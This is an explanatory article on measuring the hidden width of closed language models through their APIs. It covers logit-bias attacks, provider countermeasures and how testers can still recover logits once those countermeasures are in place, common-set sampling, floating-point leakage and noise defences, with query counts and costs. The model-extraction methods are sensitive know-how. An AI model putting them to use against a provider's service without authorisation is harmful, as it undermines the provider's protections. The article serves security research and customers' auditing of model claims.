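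Each call reveals k − 1 new logits, so a complete vector takes V/(k − 1) calls. With k = 5 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, roughly that of OpenAI's models at the time, a single prompt takes 25,000 calls. A tester who wants only the width needs logits for just over d tokens per prompt. If the width is 4,096, measuring 4,300 tokens on each of 4,300 prompts would take about 4.6 million calls, compared with more than 100 million for complete vectors.

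A tester can also recover k logits per call without the reference token, because all the probabilities add up to one. Both groups worked out this variant and found it numerically unstable. With a bias of 100, the biased tokens can take all but about e^(−100) of the total probability, and the calculation depends on that remainder, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to distinguish from zero. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the reference-token method recovered logits to 23 bits of precision, or about one part in eight million, at a quarter of a query per logit. The variant, which should have been faster, reached 11.5 bits and needed 0.64 queries per logit, because the testers often had to adjust the bias and query again.

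They also found a way to get several vectors from one call. The tester gives one token, x, a larger bias than the four tokens to be measured, so that the model writes x over and over. At each position the API returns the log probabilities of x and the other four, and each position counts as a new prompt because the text before it is one x longer. If the model writes m tokens per call, the number of calls falls by a factor of m, but the tester still pays for every token.

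### When the same query has several answers

The derivation assumes that the API returns the same numbers each time it receives the same query, but Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API did not. They modelled it as having n slightly different versions of the output and returning one at random on each call. They suggested that the differences might come from running copies of the model on different hardware.

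The tester assembles each vector from thousands of calls. If its entries come from different copies of the model, the vector corresponds to no single hidden state. It can then fall outside the d-dimensional space that contains all genuine outputs and add a dimension to the count.

Their remedy is to leave the two most likely tokens unbiased in every call. The gap between these tokens' log probabilities doesn't depend on the bias, since S cancels as before, but it differs slightly between copies, so the tester can use it to sort the results by copy. This leaves k − 2 places for biased tokens, and with n copies to separate, a complete vector takes nV/(k − 2) calls on average. For four copies and the figures above, that is about 133,000 calls instead of 25,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that enough vectors for a width of 4,096 would cost $2,724, compared with $512 for a service that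 always gives the same answer.

### Five OpenAI models with confirmed widths

Before measuring anything, Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to test five models available on 1 January 2024. The last column of the table gives the cost of recovering the whole output matrix W, up to an unknown d × d matrix. They recovered W only for ada and babbage, and estimated the cost for the others.

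| Model | Measured width | Queries for the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

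OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It let the researchers publish the first three because it had since retired those models, but asked them not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths. The chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, cost four times as much to measure as the instruct model, probably at least partly because the chat service added about seven tokens of overhead to each query and customers pay by the token.

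This confirmation is rare in research on closed models. A tester who estimates a closed model's size usually has nothing to compare the estimate with, and can only argue that a method that works on open models should work on closed ones too. Here the developer knew the true widths. For ada and babbage, the comparison also covered the recovered output matrices, which matched the real ones with a typical error of at most 0.0007 per entry after alignment by a d × d matrix. A wrong width is very unlikely to have produced that match.

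Five correct results out of five are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 45%. The public also has to rely on the researchers' account of what OpenAI told them, and one of the researchers worked at OpenAI. However, most of the others worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor, or at universities, and they had no obvious reason to falsely report agreement.

Such a measurement can show a customer differences between models that aren't clear from their names. For example, babbage-002 is a quarter narrower than babbage, so at least its output layer must be different.

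Carlini and colleagues also used the log probabilities they had collected from ada and babbage to test for LayerNorm, and both models showed the expected loss of one dimension. This fits what was already known, since GPT-3 inherited nearly all of its architecture from GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm. They couldn't repeat the test on the gpt-3.5-turbo models because they had already deleted the data for those models for security reasons.

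### An independent reading of gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues published a figure for gpt-3.5-turbo, but without confirmation from OpenAI. They measured version 0125, which OpenAI released on 1 February 2024, and collected their data between 1 and 19 February. OpenAI's confirmation to the other group covered two other versions.

They gathered nearly 6,000 output vectors, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They still concluded that the width was probably 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and 4,096 is 2¹². Also, errors in the data, whether from the researchers' own code or from OpenAI's service, could only have raised the measured width, by up to one dimension per corrupt vector.

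The first reason is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI itself had built a model with a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two, and the first LLaMA family includes widths of 5,120 and 6,656. Ellis and colleagues round their estimates using a looser convention, that widths are multiples of 128. The only multiple of 128 between 4,600 and 4,650 is 4,608.

As for the second reason, the necessary errors are possible but would have to be common. A true width of 4,096 requires at least 504 corrupt vectors, or more than 8% of the collection, while 4,608 requires a few dozen at most. The drop was less sharp than in the open Pythia models, where the same researchers found it at exactly the right place, so something probably disturbed the data. But a few dozen corrupt vectors would explain the less sharp drop as well as 500 would.

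A tester who has the vectors could largely settle whether the width is 4,096 or 4,608 by removing them one at a time and recomputing the rank. Removing a clean vector leaves the rank unchanged, because the remaining vectors already cover its direction, but removing a corrupt one lowers the rank by one, because no other vector shares its error. If the width is 4,096, about five hundred of the vectors should lower the rank when removed. Without this check, the published data support 4,608 at least as well as 4,096.

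### From width to parameter count

Finlayson and colleagues argue that gpt-3.5-turbo probably has around 7 billion active parameters, because most known transformers with its apparent width of 4,096 are about that size. They acknowledge that width alone does not determine size, but a very different parameter count would make the model unusually wide or narrow for its size, and such models often perform worse. They add that the total parameter count could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts.

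The arithmetic supports them if the model is dense. A dense model with the proportions and 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 would have 7.8 billion parameters. At a width of 4,608 it would have 9.8 billion, so the uncertainty about width alone could raise the estimate by about a quarter.

Neither the active nor the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model can be inferred from its width. Such models with a width of 4,096 range from 3 billion active parameters (LLaMA-MoE) to 22 billion (DeepSeekMoE 145B). The estimate of 7 billion therefore assumes that gpt-3.5-turbo was dense, and the measurement provides no evidence of whether it was.

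An earlier figure came from *CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft paper about a small model for writing code, which in October 2023 listed ChatGPT as having 20 billion parameters. Readers could easily have taken this for inside knowledge, given Microsoft's close partnership with OpenAI. Within days the authors withdrew the preprint, explaining that they had no direct knowledge of the true number and that the figure was conjecture from an article they had failed to cite. The rest of the research was not in question, and Microsoft's website lists a talk on *CODEFUSION* (2023) at EMNLP 2023.

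The 20-billion figure is therefore not evidence of the model's size, but it can illustrate how to check a stated size against a measured width. With a width of 4,096 and Llama 3 8B's proportions within each layer, a dense model would need about 88 layers to reach 20 billion parameters. At 4,608 it would need about 69. Either would be unusually deep for its width. If a developer instead kept Llama 3 8B's ratio of width to depth, a dense 20-billion model would have a width of about 5,700, well above the measured drop. The measurement thus counts somewhat against a dense model of 20 billion parameters, but not against a mixture of experts with 20 billion in total. In any case, the conjecture predates the version that Finlayson and colleagues measured.

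A claim of a larger parameter count would have been easier to reject. For example, a dense model with 175 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-3 model, would need more than 600 layers at either width.

### How Google and OpenAI changed their APIs

Carlini and colleagues had thought of the method in 2020 but did not realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They built a working version in November and notified the affected companies in December. In a post about the paper, they report that Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and that OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited customers' use of logit bias and log probabilities in the same query.

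OpenAI's customers noticed the change when their code stopped working. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user reported that a bias still affected which token the model produced but no longer altered the returned log probabilities. A second thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates the change to about 4 March and adds that customers could now see the top 20 log probabilities instead of the top 5. If the bias had still altered the log probabilities, this increase would have reduced the calls needed for a complete vector from 25,000 to about 5,300. OpenAI's changelog for March 2024 doesn't mention either change.

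The change removes B from the equation for y_i derived above. No bias, however large, can now bring a token into the visible ranking, so the tester can no longer see that token's log probability alongside R's.

But a tester can still recover the logits as long as the bias affects which token the service returns. At a temperature of zero, the service always returns the token with the highest logit. The tester can therefore raise the bias on token i until it replaces R in the reply, which happens when the bias equals z_R − z_i. If each query halves the range of possible values, narrowing it from 100 to one millionth takes about 27 queries per token, or 2.7 million for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. (Finlayson and colleagues give a total of 800,000, which corresponds to a base-10 logarithm rather than repeated halving.) Carlini and colleagues reduced this to 3.7 queries per logit at 18 bits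 of precision by adjusting the biases of many tokens at once, which is still about fifteen times as many queries as the reference-token method needs.

Finlayson and colleagues doubted that high cost would protect a model for long. Once a tester has d independent output vectors, every further vector is a combination of them, so the tester can obtain about d of its logits and calculate the rest. One person could pay for the first d vectors and publish them for others to use. This would make it cheaper to monitor a model for changes, but not to measure its width for the first time, because a tester has to collect those d vectors to find out what d is.

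Carlini and colleagues also considered stricter options. A provider could remove logit bias, or replace it with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve one of its main uses. Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt is less practical. The limit would have to be below the number of logits needed to find d, so a limit chosen to fit the model would reveal roughly how wide the model is. The provider would also have to track queries across all customers, since one person can open several accounts. Other options add noise or false dimensions to the outputs.

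### A leak to close or a check to keep

The two groups found essentially the same thing but drew opposite conclusions. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a security flaw. They notified the companies privately, held back the paper until the companies had responded, and deleted the data collected from OpenAI's models. They note that developers keep architectures secret partly because of competition and partly because a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. They see no immediate practical harm in someone learning a model's last layer, and they doubt that a direct extension of the method could recover the earlier layers, because the argument behind it fails at the first non-linear step. But they worry that the recovered layer could strengthen other attacks and that later methods might extract more.

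Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call the finding a feature, because customers could use it to notice unannounced changes to a model or to catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. They argued that the harm to providers is small, since a competitor who learns the width can't use it to fully reconstruct the output matrix or to improve its own model. They therefore saw no need for providers to change their APIs, and pointed out that removing logit bias would stop customers from using it to block unwanted words and control the form of a reply.

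The two groups hold similar views on the harm from revealing the width alone. They disagree mainly about how much weight to give attacks that nobody has yet developed, compared with checks that customers could carry out immediately. OpenAI's request to keep two of the widths unpublished suggests that the company, at least, considered the width itself worth protecting.

The providers' decision in 2024 blocked or made expensive the only method whose results a developer had checked against the true values for its closed models and found correct. The security argument for the decision does not account for this loss. Anthropic never faced that choice because it had not offered logit bias. Its models were not exposed to the method, and its customers could never have used it to check what they were buying.

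## Reading the hidden dimension when an API returns one log probability

After March 2024, OpenAI's customers could no longer combine logit bias with log probabilities to rebuild complete logit vectors. In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues showed that one log probability per generated token is still enough to estimate a model's width, though this costs far more and the errors are much larger. An outsider can learn more from a service that returns no log probabilities but still accepts a logit bias. How well an outsider can check a stated width therefore depends on what the API accepts and returns.

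### What the documentation lists in late 2026

Ellis and colleagues designed their method for services that have dropped logit bias, but OpenAI's documentation still lists it. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, uses the model gpt-6.2-astra in its examples and lists these options:

- log probabilities of the output tokens
- log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position
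- a logit bias from −100 to 100, which acts before sampling
- a temperature from 0 to 2

The list covers the whole interface, and a given model may not accept every option. OpenAI warns that support varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, and it refers developers to a separate guide for the exceptions. Weights & Biases, an AI software company, also lists logit bias, log probabilities and top-k log probabilities in its chat interface specification. With either interface, a tester has to try the options on the model in question.

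The 2024 method may not work even on a model that accepts all of them. It is unclear from the documentation whether a bias changes the reported log probabilities, as it did before March 2024, or only the choice of token. The 20 most likely tokens don't help much by themselves, because a rank measurement needs log probabilities for the same thousands of tokens on every prompt. Repeating a prompt returns the same 20 tokens, and the 20 differ from one prompt to the next.

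### Building a matrix from sampled tokens

Ellis and colleagues collect log probabilities for a shared set of tokens by repeated sampling, in a procedure they call common-set prompting, which is one half of a method named NightVision (the other half uses response times to estimate depth):

1. Find 20,000 prompts after which the model has no strong preference for any next token.
2. Send each prompt up to a million times at temperature 2, and record the one token that comes back each time with its log probability.
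3. Enter the results in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token, leaving a gap wherever a token never came up.
4. Delete the row or column with the largest share of gaps, and repeat until no gaps remain.
5. Estimate the width from the spectrum of the matrix that is left.

The tokens that survive step 4 are the common set. A small example shows why it pays to delete prompts as well as tokens:

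| Prompt | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seen | seen | seen | gap |
| 2 | seen | seen | seen | seen |
| 3 | seen | seen | seen | seen |
| 4 | seen | gap | gap | seen |

Only token A appeared under all four prompts. Prompt 4 has the largest share of gaps, at one half, so the procedure deletes it first. Token D then has the largest share, with a gap under one of the three remaining prompts, so the procedure deletes it next. This leaves three tokens under three prompts, with no gaps.

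The choice of prompts matters more than the temperature. After an ordinary prompt, a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, and the rest almost never appear. In one example from Ellis and colleagues, the 100 most likely tokens held 95% of the probability, which fell to 34% at temperature 2. In another, chosen for its flat distribution, their share fell from 68% to 14%.

To find flat distributions, they use five-character strings that are unlikely to appear in the model's training data, drawn from scripts and symbol sets such as Arabic, Hebrew, Braille, emoji and mathematical notation. They start with random strings, change the best one a character at a time, and keep the 20,000 strings whose most likely next token has the lowest probability.

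### How many samples the common set needs

The sample-size theorem gives the number of times the tester must repeat each prompt for at least d tokens to come up under all of the prompts, assuming every token is equally likely.

With V tokens in the vocabulary, N draws miss a particular token with probability (1 − 1/V)^N, or about e^(−N/V). The token comes up under all D prompts with probability (1 − e^(−N/V))^D, so the expected size of the common set is

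V(1 − e^(−N/V))^D

The actual size varies around this figure. Ellis and colleagues prove that the common set has at least d tokens with probability 1 − δ if the expected size is at least

d + √(2d ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)

For a width of 4,096 and a 5% chance of failure, the expected size must be about 4,259. With 20,000 prompts and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, like that of Llama 3.1 8B, each prompt then needs about 1.11 million draws.

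The number of draws per prompt grows in proportion to V ln D. The tester needs at least as many prompts as the model has hidden dimensions (D), so the total number of draws grows in proportion to V·D·ln D. Doubling D therefore slightly more than doubles the total.

Deleting prompts makes the requirement much easier to meet. With a million draws per prompt, the formula predicts only about 35 tokens common to all 20,000 prompts, but about 16,000 common to any 5,000 of them. Ellis and colleagues checked this on output distributions from SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model they used. The procedure with deletions needed fewer samples than the theorem's bound, though not by a large factor.

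Real distributions aren't uniform, and a second version of the theorem allows for that. The number of draws then depends on the rarest token the tester wants to include. If that token is ten times less likely than under a uniform distribution, each prompt needs roughly ten times as many draws.

Both versions guarantee only that the matrix is large enough. A correct reading also requires that its rows differ enough to span all d dimensions and that the weakest of those dimensions be distinguishable from rounding error.

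### Finding a bend instead of a drop

The singular values of common-set data decline smoothly, with no sharp drop at the model's width, so Ellis and colleagues look for a bend in the curve.

They first multiply the matrix by its own transpose. The eigenvalues of the product are the squares of the original singular values. They then apply the arctangent to each eigenvalue, which flattens large values towards π/2 ≈ 1.57 and leaves small ones almost unchanged. The resulting curve starts with a plateau, where the eigenvalues are large, and then falls towards zero. Two reference points on the slope bound a search range, and the estimate is the point in that range where the curve bends down most sharply. Finally, they round the estimate up to a multiple of 128.

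OLMo 3 7B is an open model with a width of 4,096. The search ran from 3,585 to 4,730, and the sharpest bend was within a few places of the true width.

One weakness of this detector is that, unlike the largest-gap rule, it depends on the scale of the numbers. It looks for its landmarks only among eigenvalues below about 3 and about 1.6. Doubling every matrix entry leaves the rank unchanged but quadruples the eigenvalues, which could shift the estimate. At temperature 2, the gaps between log probabilities are twice as large if the service reports them before applying the temperature rather than after, so a tester would have to find out which it does and rescale. Ellis and colleagues chose the detector's settings on seven models that they left out of the main test.

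### Results on 32 open models

The main test covered 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters and widths from 576 to 4,096. The width estimates were off by 23% on average. Twelve were within 10% of the true value, including four that were exact. The worst estimates, off by 49% to 64%, were all for dense models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families.

The 23% figure understates the error for large models. For models with 4 billion parameters or more, Ellis and colleagues report an average error of about 40%, even with some 800 billion tokens per model. Small models are easier to measure because a narrower model needs a smaller common set. None of the 32 models tested was wider than 4,096, half the width of LLaMA 65B.

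The average error was only 9% for mixture-of-experts models. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this is because each token passes through few experts, so fewer samples are needed to reveal all the dimensions. But the six mixture-of-experts models tested all have widths of 2,048 or less, while eight of the 26 dense models have a width of 4,096, so the difference in error may come largely from width. Separating the two explanations would require testing wide mixture-of-experts models, which include several leading open models.

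The 32 models are also less varied than they might appear, because four are successive releases of IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite model, all with the same width and depth.

### Why the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was too low

Llama 3.1 8B has the same width as OLMo 3 7B, but its search range at the maximum budget ran from 1,655 to 3,077. The detector's estimate therefore had to be between 25% and 60% too low before rounding.

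Ellis and colleagues attribute this to too few samples. Some of the model's 4,096 dimensions contributed so little to the sampled matrix that they did not yet stand out from the noise, so the bend appeared too early. The estimate is then only a lower bound and should rise with more data. Across the whole test, the average error fell steadily as the budget grew.

Llama's common set is harder to fill than OLMo's because its vocabulary is larger, with 128,256 tokens compared with 100,352. Vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation, because some of the Granite models are among the worst cases and their vocabularies are even smaller than OLMo's. Unevenness in Llama's distributions is a likelier cause, since a million draws per prompt would have been more than enough for uniform distributions once the procedure had deleted some prompts.

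Similar prompts could be another cause. Late in the search, every new candidate differs from the best string so far by one character, so the final 20,000 may include many near-copies. Near-copies tend to produce similar hidden states, which add little to the weaker dimensions, and repeating the same prompts would not fix that. A tester could check this by rerunning the procedure with strings chosen to differ more from one another.

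### What such an estimate can do for a stated width

All 32 of these models have correctly stated widths, but a tester who rejected a stated width whenever the estimate differed from it by more than 10% would have rejected 20 of them. Accepting all 32 would require a tolerance of 64%, and a stated width of 4,096 would then pass with any estimate from about 1,500 to 6,700.

As with complete logits, it is more promising to test only whether the developer understated the width, because a low estimate may just reflect too few samples. How strongly an estimate above the stated width suggests understatement depends on how often the method overestimates, but Ellis and colleagues report the size of their errors without separating overestimates from underestimates.

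Rounding up to multiples of 128 also distorts the readings. Any reading from 3,969 to 4,096 becomes 4,096, which probably contributed to some of the four exact results. A reading of 4,097 becomes 4,224, so in a test of a stated width of 4,096, the one extra dimension from uncentred log probabilities would look like a surplus of 128.

Rounding also causes an error of at least 11% in the estimate for SmolLM2-135M, which has a width of 576. For wide models, the rounding error is small compared with the other errors.

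Someone checking a stated width could centre the data and apply the formal rank test based on the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. This would avoid the detector and its settings, though noise could still obscure weak dimensions. Ellis and colleagues tested only the estimation of unknown widths, so it is unclear how well the rank test would work on common-set data.

### The cost

The maximum budget is 20,000 prompts with a million draws each, or 20 billion calls. At about 40 tokens per call, the total is 800 billion tokens. Nearly all of these are input, consisting of the prompt and a system prompt averaging 31 tokens (the standing instructions that precede the prompt). Ellis and colleagues found that most models needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens to bring the error down, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹.

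At $1 per million tokens, the median cost is $400,000. Measuring gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 through logit bias in early 2024 cost $800.

The method is also slow. For the two OLMo models with a width of 4,096, the published ratios imply about 11 billion calls, which would take about 130 days at 1,000 calls per second. A commercial provider would probably notice that many calls.

Ellis and colleagues put the cost at 12 to 190 times that of the logit-bias method. Several choices make this ratio look better than it is:

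- They calculated it only for the 23 configurations in which the error came down to 30% or less, so the hardest cases don't count.
- The logit-bias method normally finds the width to within a dimension or two, so the two costs don't buy the same accuracy.
- They assumed a version of the logit-bias method that learns one logit per call and covers the whole vocabulary. At a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that takes over 400 million calls. With five visible log probabilities and only as many tokens as the rank requires, 4.6 million are enough.

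Compared with that cheaper version, common-set prompting needs about 2,400 times as many calls.

The cost might come down. Almost all the tokens are input, so a tester would save most of the money by paying for a prompt once and drawing many replies from it. OpenAI lists an option that returns several replies per request and bills for the tokens generated in each, but says that newer models reject it. Better prompts could also reduce the number of samples, and Ellis and colleagues suspect that more efficient attacks exist.

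### From the researchers' own machines to a commercial service

Ellis and colleagues ran all 32 models themselves. They knew which model produced each output, set the numerical precision, had no limit on requests and could check every estimate against a published configuration file. OpenAI confirmed a width measured with the logit-bias method, but no developer of a closed model has confirmed one measured this way.

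The method would be particularly awkward to apply to reasoning models. It works only if sending the same prompt again leads to the same hidden state, so that each draw adds another entry to the same row of the table. A reasoning model first generates intermediate text, which differs from one call to the next, and its visible reply depends on that text, so the entries in a row would come from different hidden states. Ellis and colleagues avoided this by switching reasoning off in the Qwen models that allow it. OpenAI lists "none" among its settings for reasoning effort but notes that not every model supports every setting.

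Commercial services may also run several slightly different copies of a model, as OpenAI apparently did in 2024. A tester who sends each prompt a million times will mix results from all of them. Testers then separated the copies by sorting replies according to the gap between the log probabilities of two tokens visible in every call, but this doesn't work when each call shows only one log probability.

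### Logit bias without log probabilities

If a service returns only text but accepts a logit bias, a tester can find the gaps between logits by adjusting the bias until the chosen token changes. The fastest such search from 2024 needs 3.7 queries per logit for 18 bits of precision, or about one part in 260,000. It needs fewer queries than testing one token at a time because each reply compares many tokens at once. If the model picks one token out of 300, that token's biased logit must be at least as high as each of the other 299.

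That precision is more than enough to measure a model's width. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about three decimal digits, so their own rounding is the larger source of error.

The table shows how many calls each kind of access needs for a width of 4,096. The first two rows assume 4,300 prompts and 4,300 tokens, and the last row uses the OLMo models.

| What the service allows | Method | Approximate calls | Result |
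|---|---|---|---|
| Five log probabilities that respond to bias | Reference token | 4.6 million | Nearly exact |
| Bias that affects only the choice of token | Search by biased choices | 68 million | Should be nearly exact |
| One log probability per token, no bias | Common set | 11 billion | Within 30% |

The second row shows that hiding the log probabilities while keeping the bias protects a model's width less than removing the bias while keeping the log probabilities. At 33 tokens per call and $1 per million tokens, the search by biased choices would cost about $2,300. It works only if the provider applies the bias faithfully and gives stable answers at temperature zero.

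Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used such a measurement to recover a model's width from tokens alone. They tested TinyStories-260K, a tiny open model with a width of 64 and a vocabulary of 512 tokens. They ran the one-at-a-time search on three separate sets of random prompts, without giving the procedure the width, and found a width of 64 each time.

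Their rule for reading the width is stricter than the plain largest-gap rule because it gives no answer unless one singular value is at least ten times the next and the number of prompts exceeds the rank by at least two. With 32 to 64 prompts, it still sometimes reported a width of 1 instead of abstaining. With 72 or more, it was right on all three sets. A tester should therefore keep adding prompts until the reading stops changing, even with a rule that can abstain.

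### What floating-point rounding adds

In exact arithmetic, biased choices reveal the differences between logits but not the constant they all share. Chen and Gong found that computer arithmetic makes this constant detectable, because the numbers a computer can represent are further apart at larger magnitudes. In the usual 32-bit format, the spacing doubles at every power of two.

In their two-token example, one model assigns logits of 30 and 28 and another assigns 29.875 and 27.875, so both models give the same probabilities. The tester adds 2 to the first token's logit and 4 + 3/2²¹ to the second's. In exact arithmetic, the second token then wins in both models by about 0.0000014.

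In the first model, the sums are 32 and a number just above 32. The next number the format can represent after 32 is about 0.0000038 higher, so the computer rounds the second sum down to 32. The tokens then tie, and the first wins if the service's tie-breaking rule favours it. In the second model, both sums are just below 32, where the spacing is half as wide. The second sum rounds up to a larger number than the first, so the second token wins. The reply thus distinguishes two models that could not be told apart from any list of unbiased log probabilities.

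Chen and Gong recover the original logits of two tokens exactly, in at most 52 queries, by repeating such comparisons around a power of two. This result is guaranteed if the logits stay the same from query to query, the service adds each bias in a single 32-bit operation and breaks ties by a fixed rule, and the tester knows roughly where the logits lie.

On 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters, a search within one preselected range gave exact results for the 504 of 704 inputs that met the range assumption. Of the other 200 inputs, 103 gave wrong results and 97 were inconclusive. A longer search over two ranges, with cross-checks, recovered the logits of a small Qwen model for all 128 inputs on each of three widely used serving programs, taking 118.5 calls on average.

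The researchers controlled all these systems. A commercial service batches requests from many customers, and the batch size can change the last digits of a logit. When Chen and Gong varied the batch size on two small models, the chosen tokens stayed the same, but 15 of the 16 recovered pairs of logits differed between batch sizes.

The shared constant adds almost nothing to the width measurement, because centred logits already have the full rank in all but rare cases. In the TinyStories measurement, recovering the constants took only about 1.8% of the queries, and the ordinary search for logit differences took the rest. Chen and Gong did use the constants to recover a component common to all rows of the output matrix, which can't be determined from probabilities. This let them complete the output matrix up to an unknown 64 × 64 matrix.

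As a remedy, they also propose subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. In their tests, this removed every difference between models that had the same probabilities and changed none of the chosen tokens under 9,216 random biases. A provider could adopt it with little effect on customers, but a tester could still measure the width from the differences between logits, which the subtraction leaves intact.

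## Noisy, rounded and deliberately altered outputs

Every logit a tester collects contains some error, if only from rounding. The matrix of these errors also has singular values, and a dimension of the model is detectable only if its singular value is clearly larger than theirs. A tester can calculate in advance how large the errors' singular values will be, and therefore how much noise a width measurement can tolerate.

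### The noise edge

Suppose every entry of an n × m matrix contains an independent random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The largest singular value of the errors alone is then about

s(√n + √m)

This value is the noise edge. *Some problems in asymptotic convex geometry and random matrices* gives the formula as a limit for increasingly large matrices, provided that extreme errors are rare enough. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) calls this result the Bai–Yin law. The limit is accurate for matrices as large as those used to measure width. With normally distributed noise, a formula in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010) implies that the edge of a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix varies by about 0.1%.

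For 5,000 prompts and 5,000 tokens, √n + √m is 141.4, so errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 put the edge at 1.41. If a service rounds its log probabilities to two decimals, the errors are spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005. Their standard deviation is 0.01/√12, or about 0.0029, which puts the edge at 0.41. Each further decimal the service drops raises the edge tenfold.

The edge gives a simple test of a stated width d₀. If the claim is true, the (d₀ + 1)-th singular value can't exceed the largest singular value of the errors. If the (d₀ + 1)-th singular value is clearly above the edge, either the claim is false or the errors are not what the tester assumed.

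Dimensions weaker than the edge may disappear, but the edge is not an exact cut-off. Noise raises a weak dimension's singular value, so in a large square matrix with few true dimensions, one with half the strength of the edge can still show. Strong dimensions also lower the edge. If 4,096 of them fill most of a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, the remaining noise behaves like that of a 904 × 904 matrix, and its edge is 0.60 instead of 1.41. A tester who counts only singular values above 1.41 may therefore underestimate the width, but should not overestimate it.

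*The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013) proposes a stricter cut-off, which would be 1.63 in this example. It is meant to minimize the error in reconstructing a matrix, so it discards real dimensions that are too noisy to help.

All these figures assume independent errors. With s = 0.01, the squared errors in the example add up to about 2,500. Independent errors spread this total over 5,000 directions, none with a singular value much above 1.41. If the error pattern is the same for every prompt, the whole total falls in one direction, with a singular value of 50. The tester can remove that pattern by subtracting the average over all prompts, but other patterns are harder to recognise. *ScreeNOT* (2020) treats correlated noise of unknown structure and finds that the best threshold then follows a much more complicated formula.

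### Errors from ordinary serving

Only errors that arise during or after the last multiplication can raise the rank of the outputs above d. An error e in the final hidden state h changes the logits from Wh to W(h + e), which is still a weighted sum of the d columns of W. An error in W itself produces a slightly different matrix that also has d columns.

Quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory, introduces the harmless kind of error. Carlini and colleagues tested whether it would add enough noise to defeat their method by comparing LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They found the same width from the same number of queries at all three precisions. They tested only one model, but the algebra gives good reason to expect the same result for others.

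Rounding the logits themselves is more serious. Ellis and colleagues explain that a matrix of log probabilities from a model that runs in bfloat16 nearly always has full rank. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/8 apart. Rounding logits in that range to bfloat16 puts the edge of a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix at about 5.1, twelve times as high as the edge from rounding to two decimals. With float16, the other common 16-bit format, the spacing in that range is 1/64 and the edge is 0.64.

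Rounding usually lowers the estimated number of dimensions because it hides the weakest ones. Averaging repeated queries doesn't help if the service rounds the same logits in the same way each time.

Differences between copies of a model inflate the estimated hidden size mainly when a single output vector combines entries from several copies. Finlayson and colleagues sorted the entries by copy, but averaging can also work. If the copies share an output matrix, the average gap between two logits equals the gap that the copies' average hidden state would produce. With enough repeated queries, the combined vector approaches the space of outputs that a single copy can produce.

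Averaging doesn't help if a service routes requests between models with different output matrices, because the average contains directions from both. The tester can recognise routing by tracking the rank as the number of prompts grows. The rank for a single model with a width of 4,096 stops rising at 4,096. If the service uses two models of that width and one of them answers 10% of the prompts, the rank is 4,096 + 500 = 4,596 after 5,000 prompts and 4,696 after 6,000, and it continues to rise until about 41,000 prompts.

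The same check could have helped decide whether gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of 4,096 or 4,608. If the width was 4,096, corrupt or misrouted outputs would have kept adding dimensions, and another 6,000 vectors would have raised the reading by about 500, whereas if it was 4,608, the reading would have barely changed.

The table summarises these effects, along with the deliberate changes discussed below.

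| Cause | Effect on the measured width | Does averaging repeated queries help? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised weights | Little or none | Not needed |
| Rounded logits or log probabilities | Too low, or no clear drop | No, if the rounding is always the same |
| Entries from several copies of a model | Too high | Yes, if the copies share an output matrix |
| Routing between different models | Too high, up to the sum of the widths | No |
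| Occasional corrupt outputs | Too high, by up to one per output | Yes, if most repeats are clean |
| Added noise, new for each query | Too low, or no clear drop | Yes |
| Added noise, fixed for each prompt | Too low, or no clear drop | No |
| Added false dimensions | Too high | Not reliably |

### Noise added on purpose

A provider that wants to hide a model's width can add noise to the logits. Carlini and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this defence on GPT-2 and on OpenAI's ada and babbage. They added random noise to logits they had already recovered and recomputed the output matrix. They then measured how much it differed from the true matrix for GPT-2, and from the matrix they had extracted without noise for ada and babbage.

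They say more noise makes the matrix harder to extract but the model less useful. They measured the error in the extracted matrix, so their experiment doesn't show how much noise would hide the width. The noise edge gives a rough estimate of that amount. Raising the edge to 100 in a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix takes noise with a standard deviation of 0.71. An error of that size in a token's logit roughly doubles or halves its odds against another token. Noise of 0.01 changes the odds by only 1%, but it hides only very weak dimensions.

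The provider could limit the damage by drawing tokens from the original probabilities and adding noise only to the reported ones. The text would then be unaffected, but customers who rely on the log probabilities would get less accurate data.

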